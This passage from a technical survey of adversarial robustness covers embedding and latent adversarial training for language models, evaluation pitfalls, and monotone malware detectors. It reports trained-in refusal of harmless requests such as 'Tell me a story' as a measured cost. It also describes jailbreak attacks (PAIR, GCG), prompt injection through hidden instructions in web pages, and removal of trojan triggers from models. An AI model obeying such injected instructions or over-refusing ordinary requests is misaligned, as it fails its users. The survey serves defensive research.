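$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

E(x) is the list of embeddings, δᵢ is the change to the i-th one, and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Training then adjusts the model's settings θ:

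$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big)+\log p_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary prompts u with helpful answers v, because a model trained only on the first two can end up refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary prompts and instead keeps the model close to its original version.

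### What a radius in embedding space means

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average length of a model's embeddings. They used 0.1 for two models, 0.075 for one and 0.05 for two others. If the average length is 2, a setting of 0.1 lets each embedding move by up to 0.2.

In a test on Gemma, a small model from Google, a larger perturbation radius made the model more robust but less useful. The radius therefore controls this tradeoff and does not mark the point where a person would see a difference, since people do not see embeddings.

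Most points in the ball do not correspond to any text. Suppose a language has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are about 1.41 apart. With a radius of 0.1, the ball around each token does not contain the other, so training never tries replacing one token with the other. A person could not say what an embedding between the two tokens means, so it has no oracle label. Training the model to refuse at that point therefore cannot contradict a correct label, as training it to label a deer "frog" would. But the model may then also refuse harmless prompts with similar embeddings, so the harm from a large radius has to be measured on real prompts.

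It is not obvious why such training would protect against real prompts, which lie outside the ball. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical explanation. Fu and Wang study a simplified language model that predicts a number from examples in its prompt. An attacker alters some of the examples, while training alters only their embeddings. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack that falls as the training radius grows. However, their inputs are continuous numbers, so the proof does not cover the gaps between real tokens.

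The effect of the limit also depends on how much the embedding stretches its inputs in each direction. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks another to a tenth, a limit of 0.1 on the embedding change allows an input change of up to 0.01 in the first direction and up to 1 in the second. Fu and Wang find that stretching factors should be neither too large nor too small. They added a penalty for uneven factors to CAT and report a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness across six language models and six attacks.

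### Gains and costs of embedding attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. CAT made all of them more robust on average. PAIR, an attack that rewords the request, succeeded against the Zephyr model 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but it still succeeded often against two other models trained with CAT. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests. The embedding attacks were essential, because training Gemma the same way without them did not make it more robust.

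CAT slightly lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that these tests can miss a larger loss of usefulness, because researchers usually run them without chat formatting but run safety tests with it. With chat formatting, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, including "Tell me a story".

That model had partly learned to refuse blunt phrasing, because most of its harmful training examples were blunt instructions. It answered some harmful requests after a simple change of style, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed similar behaviour in their own models. Small perturbations of each blunt request evidently do not cover every other way of asking for the same thing. However, CAT and CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2.

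### Attacks on internal activations

A language model processes embeddings in a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer produces are called activations. Latent adversarial training attacks these numbers instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers f and later layers g, and changed one part of the usual objective:

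$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The attack now adds the change δ to the output of f. Later layers represent more abstract concepts, so Casper and colleagues expected that an attack there could trigger a failure without finding the input that causes it. No real attacker has access to the activations, and some of the altered activations could not result from any real input. The method deliberately allows such changes because developers want to cover failures they have not foreseen. To avoid meaningless regions of activation space, it keeps each activation within its range on real inputs.

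This makes ε even harder to interpret than in embedding space. Casper and colleagues compared results across a range of values. They say that it is unclear what the size of ε means and that they know of no principled way to choose it. Different neurons' activations also vary on different scales, but adjusting the distance for this made no clear difference.

Casper and colleagues found that latent training usually gave a better trade-off than training on attacked inputs or embeddings. The gain was large for images but only about 1% for a text classifier, which they tested on attacks written by people. They also tried to remove trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model, from language models. On one dataset, latent training removed trojans better than training on attacked embeddings did, but on another it did worse. With some settings, both methods made a trojan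 stronger.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues directed the attack at a specific harmful answer, as CAT does. They attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit chosen by trial. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Refusal training uses harmful requests without attacks, and the last column adds attacks on both the embeddings and the activations. GCG is an attack that adds text to the request.

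| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of the strongest of six attacks | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |

The full method lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as much computation as refusal training. The automatic grader may have counted too many successes, but Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts by hand that still worked on the trained model.

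They had clearer success against trojans than Casper and colleagues did. They trained without the trigger, using only examples of the kind of harmful answer it produces. For one of five trojans, a score for safe behaviour when the trigger was present rose from −12.9 to 2.7 after training with latent attacks, but only to −8.7 after the same training without them. The training involved no limit on changes to the prompt, so it could protect against a trigger of any length.

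The method was less effective at removing knowledge. After training models to forget hazardous material, Sheshadri and colleagues retrained them on two examples of it. Models that had been trained to forget with latent training regained 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% for those trained without it. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to much larger ones.

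### Combining embedding attacks with real text

Newer methods bring real prompts back into training. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this combination improves on training with embedding attacks alone and takes about as long as CAT or CAPO. Some useful attacks therefore seem to lie outside the embedding balls, as the models' sensitivity to phrasing would suggest.

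Training on text may also need a smaller budget than the attack it defends against. According to the same 2026 paper, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave theoretical and experimental evidence that training on short pieces of added text protects against pieces quadratically longer. Doubling the length used in training would then roughly quadruple the length the model can resist. This evidence concerns only text added to a request, and an attacker can also reword the request itself.

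## Measuring robustness without a fixed size limit

A perturbation budget lets an evaluator automatically give each attacked image the label of the original (label propagation) and compare the scores of different networks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add that a claim of robustness has to specify the attacker, because otherwise no experiment can refute it.

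Carlini and colleagues accept that a norm-bounded attacker does not represent real attackers well. They still defend the test, arguing that a network that fails within the norm bound will almost certainly also fail against a realistic attacker. This argument is convincing for digital images but weaker for programs, where side effects can make a feature-space attack impossible to carry out.

### Accuracy curves and smallest changes

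Accuracy at a single ε gives no information about an attacker who goes slightly further. An evaluator can instead look for the smallest change that makes the classifier f wrong on each input x with label y, and average the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

D is a distance, such as the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Suppose a test has five inputs whose smallest successful changes are 0, 3, 6, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255. The first value is 0 because the classifier gets that input wrong without any attack.

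| Budget | Inputs still classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 3, 6, 10 and 20 | 80% |
| 8/255 | 10 and 20 | 40% |
| 16/255 | 20 | 20% |
| 32/255 | None | 0% |

The median smallest change is 6 and the mean is 7.8. A second network with smallest changes of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9 has the same clean accuracy, the same accuracy at 8/255 and the same median, but its accuracy at 16/255 is zero. The mean distinguishes the two networks, but a single input can distort it. If the first network's last input needed a change of 200 instead of 20, the mean would rise to 43.8, although the other four inputs would be no less fragile. The full curve of accuracy against budget avoids both problems.

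Some attacks search for the smallest change directly, so one run per input gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. PGD works at a fixed budget, so the evaluator has to repeat it at different sizes. If an attack succeeds at 32/255, a binary search needs only five more runs to find the smallest budget, in steps of 1/255, at which it works.

A smallest-change score drops the limit ε but keeps the norm, so replacing the background still counts as a very large change. The labelling problem remains too, because the change that alters the network's prediction may also alter the oracle label. At least half of MNIST digits have an image of a different digit within an ℓ2 distance of 9, so Carlini and colleagues reject any claim that the median smallest change on MNIST is larger than 9.

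### Oversized attacks as a check

Testing far beyond the budget is useful even to an evaluator who cares only about small changes, because it exposes faulty attacks. A larger budget ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed successful changes that the attack at the smaller budget found.

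Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack with no limit at all. It should then succeed on every input, if only by turning the image into a genuine example of another class. Even a perfect classifier scores 0% on this test, because the benchmark keeps the starting label. A score above zero usually means that the attack is broken. (The exception is a classifier that gives every input the same label.)

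Some robustness scores are impossible even when the perturbation size is limited. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, as with the MNIST squares, so no classifier can beat guessing. Carlini and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 (51/255) already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used these checks to help find errors in published results. One defence combined several classifiers so that they could correct each other's mistakes. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, a sign of gradient masking. A better attack reduced accuracy at a budget of about 8/255 from the reported 57% to 5%.

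Another defence was meant to detect altered speech recordings. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the start of the full transcription. The developers had tested it with an attack that could add any amount of noise. Because this attack still failed on some recordings, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it must contain an error. The most important correction changed the target text for the first part of the recording. The corrected attack always succeeded, with a median change of 46 steps on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended recognizer.

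### Hardness inversion

Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for any result in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker. One example is accuracy that rises with ε. Another is higher accuracy under white-box attacks than under black-box ones, even though an attacker who knows the network's internals can still use the black-box method. A third is higher accuracy under untargeted attacks than under targeted ones, even though an attacker who wants any wrong label can accept whichever one a targeted attack produces.

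Suppose a network keeps 60% accuracy under a white-box attack and 45% under a black-box attack. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, so the network's accuracy against that attacker is at most 45%, and the 60% shows only that the first attack was weak. The same reasoning applies to individual images. If two attacks each fool 20 out of 100 images, with no overlap, each attack alone leaves 80% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves 60%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it.

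An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed were weaker than reported. They also note that computing robustness exactly within a norm ball is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a further check that compares the attack with random changes on a test of adjustable difficulty. The evaluator starts with the hardest version and makes it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random changes succeed nearly as often at that difficulty, the attack is probably too weak to measure robustness.

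### Adaptive attacks and automated suites

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from three leading machine learning conferences and substantially weakened every one, using only well-known techniques. The developers of 12 of the defences confirmed the results. Four of the CIFAR-10 results are below, with budgets that differ between rows.

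| Defence | Accuracy before the new attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% | 11% |

K-Winners-Take-All sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient at any one point is of little use to an attacker. The new attack estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly different versions of the image. Mixup Inference averages the network's predictions over blends of the input with other images. The version in the table also used adversarial training, and a comparable network without the blending scored 42.5%, so the blending added little.

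Breaking Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to make different predictions, required almost no new ideas. Its developers had run their attacks for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size of PGD reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running it for 250 steps reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeating it three times reduced accuracy to 7%. An attack published after the defence made the network misclassify the remaining images.

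AutoAttack, the automated suite behind RobustBench, saves evaluators much of this work but doesn't replace attacks designed by hand. Its creators had tested it on four of the same 13 defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can be enough, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

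Automation depends on the budget as well, because AutoAttack relies on label propagation.

### What takes the place of the budget

Without a perturbation budget, in practice people have to judge what each attacked input shows. They are too slow to do this during adversarial training, but they can check the few images that an attacker submits in a test.

Without a size limit, the success rate is uninformative because an unlimited attacker always succeeds eventually. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance the attack needed. But if the attacker doesn't care about distance, the evaluator has to measure something the attacker can run out of, such as queries, time or money. Cost budgets for tabular data follow this approach. Suppose one image filter fails after a median of 6 attempts and another after 60,000. Both have 0% accuracy against an unlimited attacker, but a website that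 blocks users after ten suspicious uploads would be much safer with the second.

The number of attempts, unlike a distance, depends on the attacker's skill. A defence that survives for a month may be strong, or only careless attackers may have tried to break it. An evaluator therefore needs to give capable people a reason to try, such as a prize.

Evaluators can also let the classifier abstain, which is reasonable for an image with no oracle label. But a classifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, so the test needs a minimum coverage, the share of ordinary inputs the classifier must answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing how clean accuracy changes as the classifier rejects inputs more readily.

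### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that combines most of these elements. The classifier must label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. They chose this task because people can do it reliably for any image and ordinary networks can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered pictures, yet it is too hard to solve without machine learning.

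The proposed rules are as follows:

1. A defence qualifies if it classifies 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly and abstains on the rest. It must also resist every attack image that anyone has submitted before.
2. Attackers receive the trained network and all of its code. They may submit any image, whether they altered a photograph, drew a picture or simply found one.
3. Human judges label the image. It counts only if they all agree that it clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle.
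4. If the network gives the other answer, the defence has lost. Abstaining is always safe, but one confident error is enough to lose.
5. The first defence to last 90 days after the organizers put a prize on it wins half of the prize money. The other half goes to successful attackers.

Judges must agree unanimously on an image's label, which replaces label propagation from the original image. An image halfway between a bird and a bicycle therefore cannot break a defence, and neither can a bird that an attacker has turned into a bicycle if the network classifies it as a bicycle. An ordinary benchmark with a large ε would count both as failures of the defence.

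Failing a defense for one confident error is a much stricter standard than robust accuracy. Suppose a network is wrong about one ordinary picture in 100,000. Its clean accuracy is 99.999%, but an attacker with enough pictures can find an error by running the network on all of them. Only abstention can protect an imperfect network from this method, called the test-set attack. The rules let each team submit ten images a day, which limits the judges' work, but attackers can still test millions of images on their own copy of the network and submit only those that fool it.

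The contest's result is less detailed than an accuracy curve. If attackers break every defence, the contest can rank the defences only by how long they lasted, which depends partly on how many people tried to break them. Surviving for 90 days would be evidence of robustness but not proof, and only for the task of telling birds from bicycles.

Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues held a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two make norm-bounded changes without using gradients, and the third rotates and shifts the image. Brown and colleagues expected some entrants to pass by tailoring a defence to these attacks, so passing is only weak evidence of resistance to arbitrary images. The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the warm-up results among others, all as accuracies at 80% coverage.

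| Defence | Clean | Rotation and shift | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES, second version (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry appears to have solved the warm-up, but the repository describes this only as a claim that the organizers were checking while they prepared to launch the full contest. In November 2025, almost six years after the entry, the repository still contained no confirmation, no results from a contest phase, and no other sign that anyone had competed under the unrestricted rules.

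### A competition that rewarded small changes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that drew about a hundred teams and 3,007 submissions. The organizers, led by Alibaba and Tsinghua University, wanted to encourage large, visible changes that leave the object recognizable. Teams competed only as attackers, altering photographs the organizers supplied in order to fool networks the organizers chose.

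The first two stages used an automatic score:

$$S = 100\times S_{\mathrm{ASR}}\times S_{\mathrm{FID}}\times S_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}$$

S_ASR is the share of images that fooled the networks. S_FID falls as the set of altered images becomes statistically less like the set of originals, and S_LPIPS falls as the LPIPS distance between each image and its original grows. The organizers added S_LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures that networks were already known to misclassify.

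The formula penalizes visible changes. An LPIPS distance up to 0.2 carries no penalty, but the factor falls to about 0.71 at 0.45 and to zero at 0.7, so a large sticker could score zero even if it always worked. If S_FID is 1, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at an LPIPS distance of 0.45 scores about 64, while one that succeeds only 70% of the time at 0.2 scores 70.

In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. They judged whether the meaning had changed and rated the image quality, giving the top rating to images that looked essentially the same as the original. The winning team responded by reimposing a norm limit on its perturbations. It tried ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 and chose, for each image, the smallest that seemed likely to work.

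The runner-up's high final score may have come mainly from fooling the network more often. Figures from the winning team imply that the runner-up's final attack succeeded on about 92% of images, compared with about 78% for the winner. The same figures give the runner-up an average quality of 2.3 out of 5, below the winner's 2.85. Chen and colleagues instead say that the runner-up did well because most of its images had good visual quality, even though it had the lowest success rates of the top five teams in the earlier stages.

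### Whether "unrestricted" images look real

"Unrestricted" now has two meanings. Brown and colleagues allow any image with a clear label, even an obviously altered one. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define an unrestricted adversarial example as one that has no norm limit but still looks unmodified. They attribute this requirement partly to the bird-or-bicycle contest, although its rules do not include it. Their definition would exclude the "toaster" patch and the lines drawn across MNIST digits.

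Fazlija and colleagues tested whether six published attacks meet their definition. Three change an image's colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The attacks targeted an ImageNet network adversarially trained at 4/255. 346 people who passed screening for colour blindness and attention each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

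The study used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the two groups' average ratings differ by less than a set margin, in this case 0.2. It didn't use an ordinary significance test because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two groups look the same. All six attacks failed the equivalence test.

| Attack | Type | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
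|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Even AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had a gap of about 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the network does not correlate with imperceptibility. The figures look more like a trade-off, since the most successful attack was the easiest to notice and AdvPP was the least successful, but six attacks are too few to settle this.

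The conditions made it hard for the attacks to go unnoticed. The network resisted small changes, which may have forced the attacks to make larger ones, and participants had practised spotting modified images. The results therefore apply to people looking for tampering, and a busy moderator might miss more. The ratings also don't measure whether people could still recognize the object. If they could, Natural Color Fool is a serious threat when the attacker doesn't mind being noticed, because it defeated an adversarially trained network on 92% of images.

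Automatic measures were poor substitutes for human raters. A combined score from eight standard measures ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found it the least convincing. One of the eight was a version of the Fréchet distance. The ImageNet competition had also used a version in its automatic score, but with a different underlying network. The language model GPT-4o did better and cost about $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study. It recognized most altered images from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

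### Evaluating language models

For language models, it is hard even to define a successful attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classification. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the study of 13 defences, and Carlini helped write the evaluation guide and the contest rules. Much of the case for stricter testing therefore comes from a small group of researchers.

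Their main example is the jailbreak. In image classification, the correct label depends on the image, so researchers needed a limit to stop attackers from simply replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural reason to limit the prompt. Some successful jailbreaks are trivial, however. For example, a model may repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied, which reveals nothing new, and no agreed rule excludes such cases.

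Finding the worst prompt is also harder than finding the worst image, because text changes in discrete steps and "harmful" has no formula whose gradient an attack could follow. Researchers often search instead for a prompt that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, which is an imperfect proxy for a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. A defence that survives an automated search may therefore fail against a person, whereas for image classifiers the automated search is usually the stronger test.

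Evaluators commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless, and attackers can also fool them. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. Human judges don't fully solve the problem, because someone without expertise cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also update their models without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

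These difficulties vary between problems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal is often clear here, because an evaluator can check whether, for example, the model sent an unauthorized e-mail. The number of possible attacks is still unlimited, but success is easier to recognize than with jailbreaks.

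Rando and colleagues also respond to four opposing views:

- The problems may look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions and started on real security. The paper leaves this objection largely unanswered, and it is a strong one, since Gilmer and colleagues had asked for exactly that change.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The reply is that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
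- Several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that complex and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The reply is that typical attacks may fail more often while the worst case has barely improved.

The last disagreement is partly about which measure to use. If the median time needed to break a model rises from ten minutes to ten hours, a worst-case test shows no progress because the attacker still succeeds. But the change would greatly help a company that can detect and block attackers within an hour. If one answer could cause a catastrophe, though, a single success may matter more than the median time.

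Rando and colleagues recommend that research papers state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration on a loosely defined problem can be enough to expose a vulnerability. To advance understanding, they want narrow problems with exact rules, similar to robustness in a norm ball. One of their examples is a jailbreak that may add only a prefix of fixed length. Such a rule would let researchers compare defences again, but a model that resisted every 20-word prefix could still fail when someone rewrote the whole request.

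## Defences that do not depend on a size limit

A spam filter that withstands five added words may still fail once the spammer adds more. Researchers call a malware or spam detector monotone if adding a feature to an input never lowers the input's malicious score. Once such a detector blocks an input, no amount of added material will get it through.

### Why additions cannot help

The simplest example is a linear detector with no negative weights. It computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and blocks x if the score is above 0. If x′ is the same input with features added, then

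$$\begin{aligned} s(x')-s(x)&=\sum_i w_i\,(x'_i-x_i)\\ &\ge 0\quad\text{because } w_i\ge 0 \text{ and } x'_i\ge x_i \end{aligned}$$

In the earlier spam example, each harmless word subtracted 0.5 from a score of 4.0. Here a harmless word cannot have a weight below zero, so the score stays at 4.0 or higher however many the attacker adds.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on two detectors for malicious Windows programs and on a spam filter. One malware detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the other looks for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew everything about the detectors but could only add content.

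| Detector | Malicious inputs caught without attack, ordinary | Same, non-negative weights | Evasion by additions, ordinary | Same, non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 e-mail | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 e-mail | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary spam filters failed after the attacker added seven words to each message in the 2006 collection, or four in the 2007 one. The monotone versions resisted every addition but missed more spam when nobody was attacking, because harmless words could no longer count in a message's favour. On the 2006 e-mail, the ordinary filter missed fewer than 1 in 100 spam messages, while the monotone one missed 18 in 100. About 9% of the messages that the monotone filter blocked were legitimate, compared with 3% for the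 ordinary one.

The 0.6% of files that evaded MalConv did so because of how it pads its input. MalConv fills the unused space after each file with a special padding value, which the network had learned to treat as a slight sign of malware. Content added to a file replaces some of this padding in the detector's input, so it can lower the malware score. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding to contribute nothing to the score.

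### Monotone networks

In a network with several layers, constraining only the last one isn't enough, because harmless features can still cancel suspicious ones in the earlier layers. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) constrained the output layer of DeepDrebin, an Android malware detector, and an attack with full knowledge of the detector still succeeded every time. *Mal2GCN* (2021) also reports that both parts of its network needed non-negative weights, and cites later studies in which added content fooled the non-negative MalConv.

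Constraining every layer of DeepDrebin stopped the attack but reduced its F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.) Herzog and colleagues therefore designed a detector, MalSets, that needs the constraint only at the end. It turns each feature s of an app into a list of numbers φ(s). For each position j in the list, it keeps the largest value that any feature in the app's set S produces:

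$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\varphi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Suppose one feature of a malicious app has a value of 3, and the attacker adds ten harmless features with values of −0.5 each. A detector that adds up the values gets −2, but one that takes the maximum still gets 3. Adding features can never lower a maximum, so φ, which assigns the values, can be any network.

Herzog and colleagues trained this and other detectors on Android apps from 2021, retrained them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, though the researchers calculated the effect on the features without building the altered apps. In the last two columns of the table, the attacker alters every malicious app, and the altered apps also enter the monthly retraining.

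| Detector | F1 without attack | F1, attacker stops once the app passes | F1, attacker continues until it passes by a wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Monotone decision trees (MonoGBT) | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| DeepDrebin, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
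| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Incer and colleagues published the MonoGBT design in 2018. According to Herzog and colleagues, Incer's team reported that the detection rate dropped by about 13% and considered this a trade-off for security.

MalSets is the best of the monotone detectors, but its advantage over its own unconstrained version depends on how common attacks are. The constraint gains 1.7 or 8.1 points when attackers alter every malicious app, but loses 9.7 points when nobody attacks. The unconstrained version performed this well under attack only because it kept training on altered apps. When its training data excluded those apps, the same attack evaded it 96.5% of the time. The constraint is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot collect and label new attacks quickly.

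A monotone detector cannot avoid some errors. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one plus others, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it must either miss the malware or block both apps. Herzog and colleagues find that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when it uses all features.

### Removing and replacing features

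The guarantee covers only additions. If a monotone spam filter gives "pills" a weight of 2.0 and "tablets" a weight of 0.3, a spammer who replaces "pills" with "tablets" lowers the score by 1.7. Malware authors can also pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that a detector that doesn't run the program cannot read its contents. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to detectors that do run the program. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and disguise from their tests, and consider removing malicious features from a working program an open problem.

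Attackers who only add content can still escape the guarantee if the detector's features are badly chosen. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the features must also be monotone, and that common ones such as histograms often are not. For example, adding harmless code to a file lowers a feature that records the share of suspicious code. The paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. The difficult part is therefore finding features that the attacker can increase but not reduce, much like the conserved features of malicious PDF files.

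Photographs have no obvious features of this kind, because an attacker can make any pixel lighter or darker, and neither change is evidence of any particular class. A malware author also wants only one wrong answer, "harmless", while an attacker on an image classifier may want any of many labels. Fleshman and colleagues tried non-negative weights on images, but they acknowledge that PGD and other strong attacks defeat that version.

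### Refusing to answer

A monotone detector accepts any file it has no evidence against, including a packed program it cannot read. A more cautious system could refuse such files, or send them to a person. The usual rule is to answer only if some measure of confidence c(x) reaches a threshold t. An attacker who wants the output B then needs

$$f(x')=B\quad\text{and}\quad c(x')\ge t$$

Whether refusal helps depends on what the system does next. A phone that doesn't recognize a face can ask for a passcode, so a thief gains nothing from a refusal. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied passed uncertain pages to human experts, who could still block them. But if a camera at an unguarded door admits anyone it can't match to a list of banned people, a banned visitor only has to be unrecognizable. Causing a refusal is also enough for an attacker who wants a car to ignore a stop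 sign or to overwhelm a website's reviewers with strange uploads.

A defence that refuses inputs will also refuse some from honest users. On CIFAR-10, Fleshman and colleagues considered refusing every image that their non-negative network classified with 40% confidence or less. This would have lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.2 percentage points and completely stopped one type of targeted attack, which never reached that confidence. Stronger attacks do defeat the network, however, so this result proves little about a determined attacker.

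Large changes don't necessarily make a classifier less confident. The printed "toaster" sticker made a classifier output that label with 99% confidence, so rejecting predictions below any ordinary confidence threshold would not have stopped the attack. A rule that detects unfamiliar inputs is itself a classifier, and an attacker can search for inputs that it fails to flag, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did with a detector of altered speech recordings.

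### Training on attacks written by people

If people label the attacks, adversarial training can also be done without any distance limit, even the learned one used in perceptual adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) let attackers write any text and paid people to judge the result.

The task was to continue a story without injuring anyone. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury. A failure was an injurious sentence that the classifier accepted. Training took place in three rounds:

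1. Contractors wrote examples by hand that fooled the classifier.
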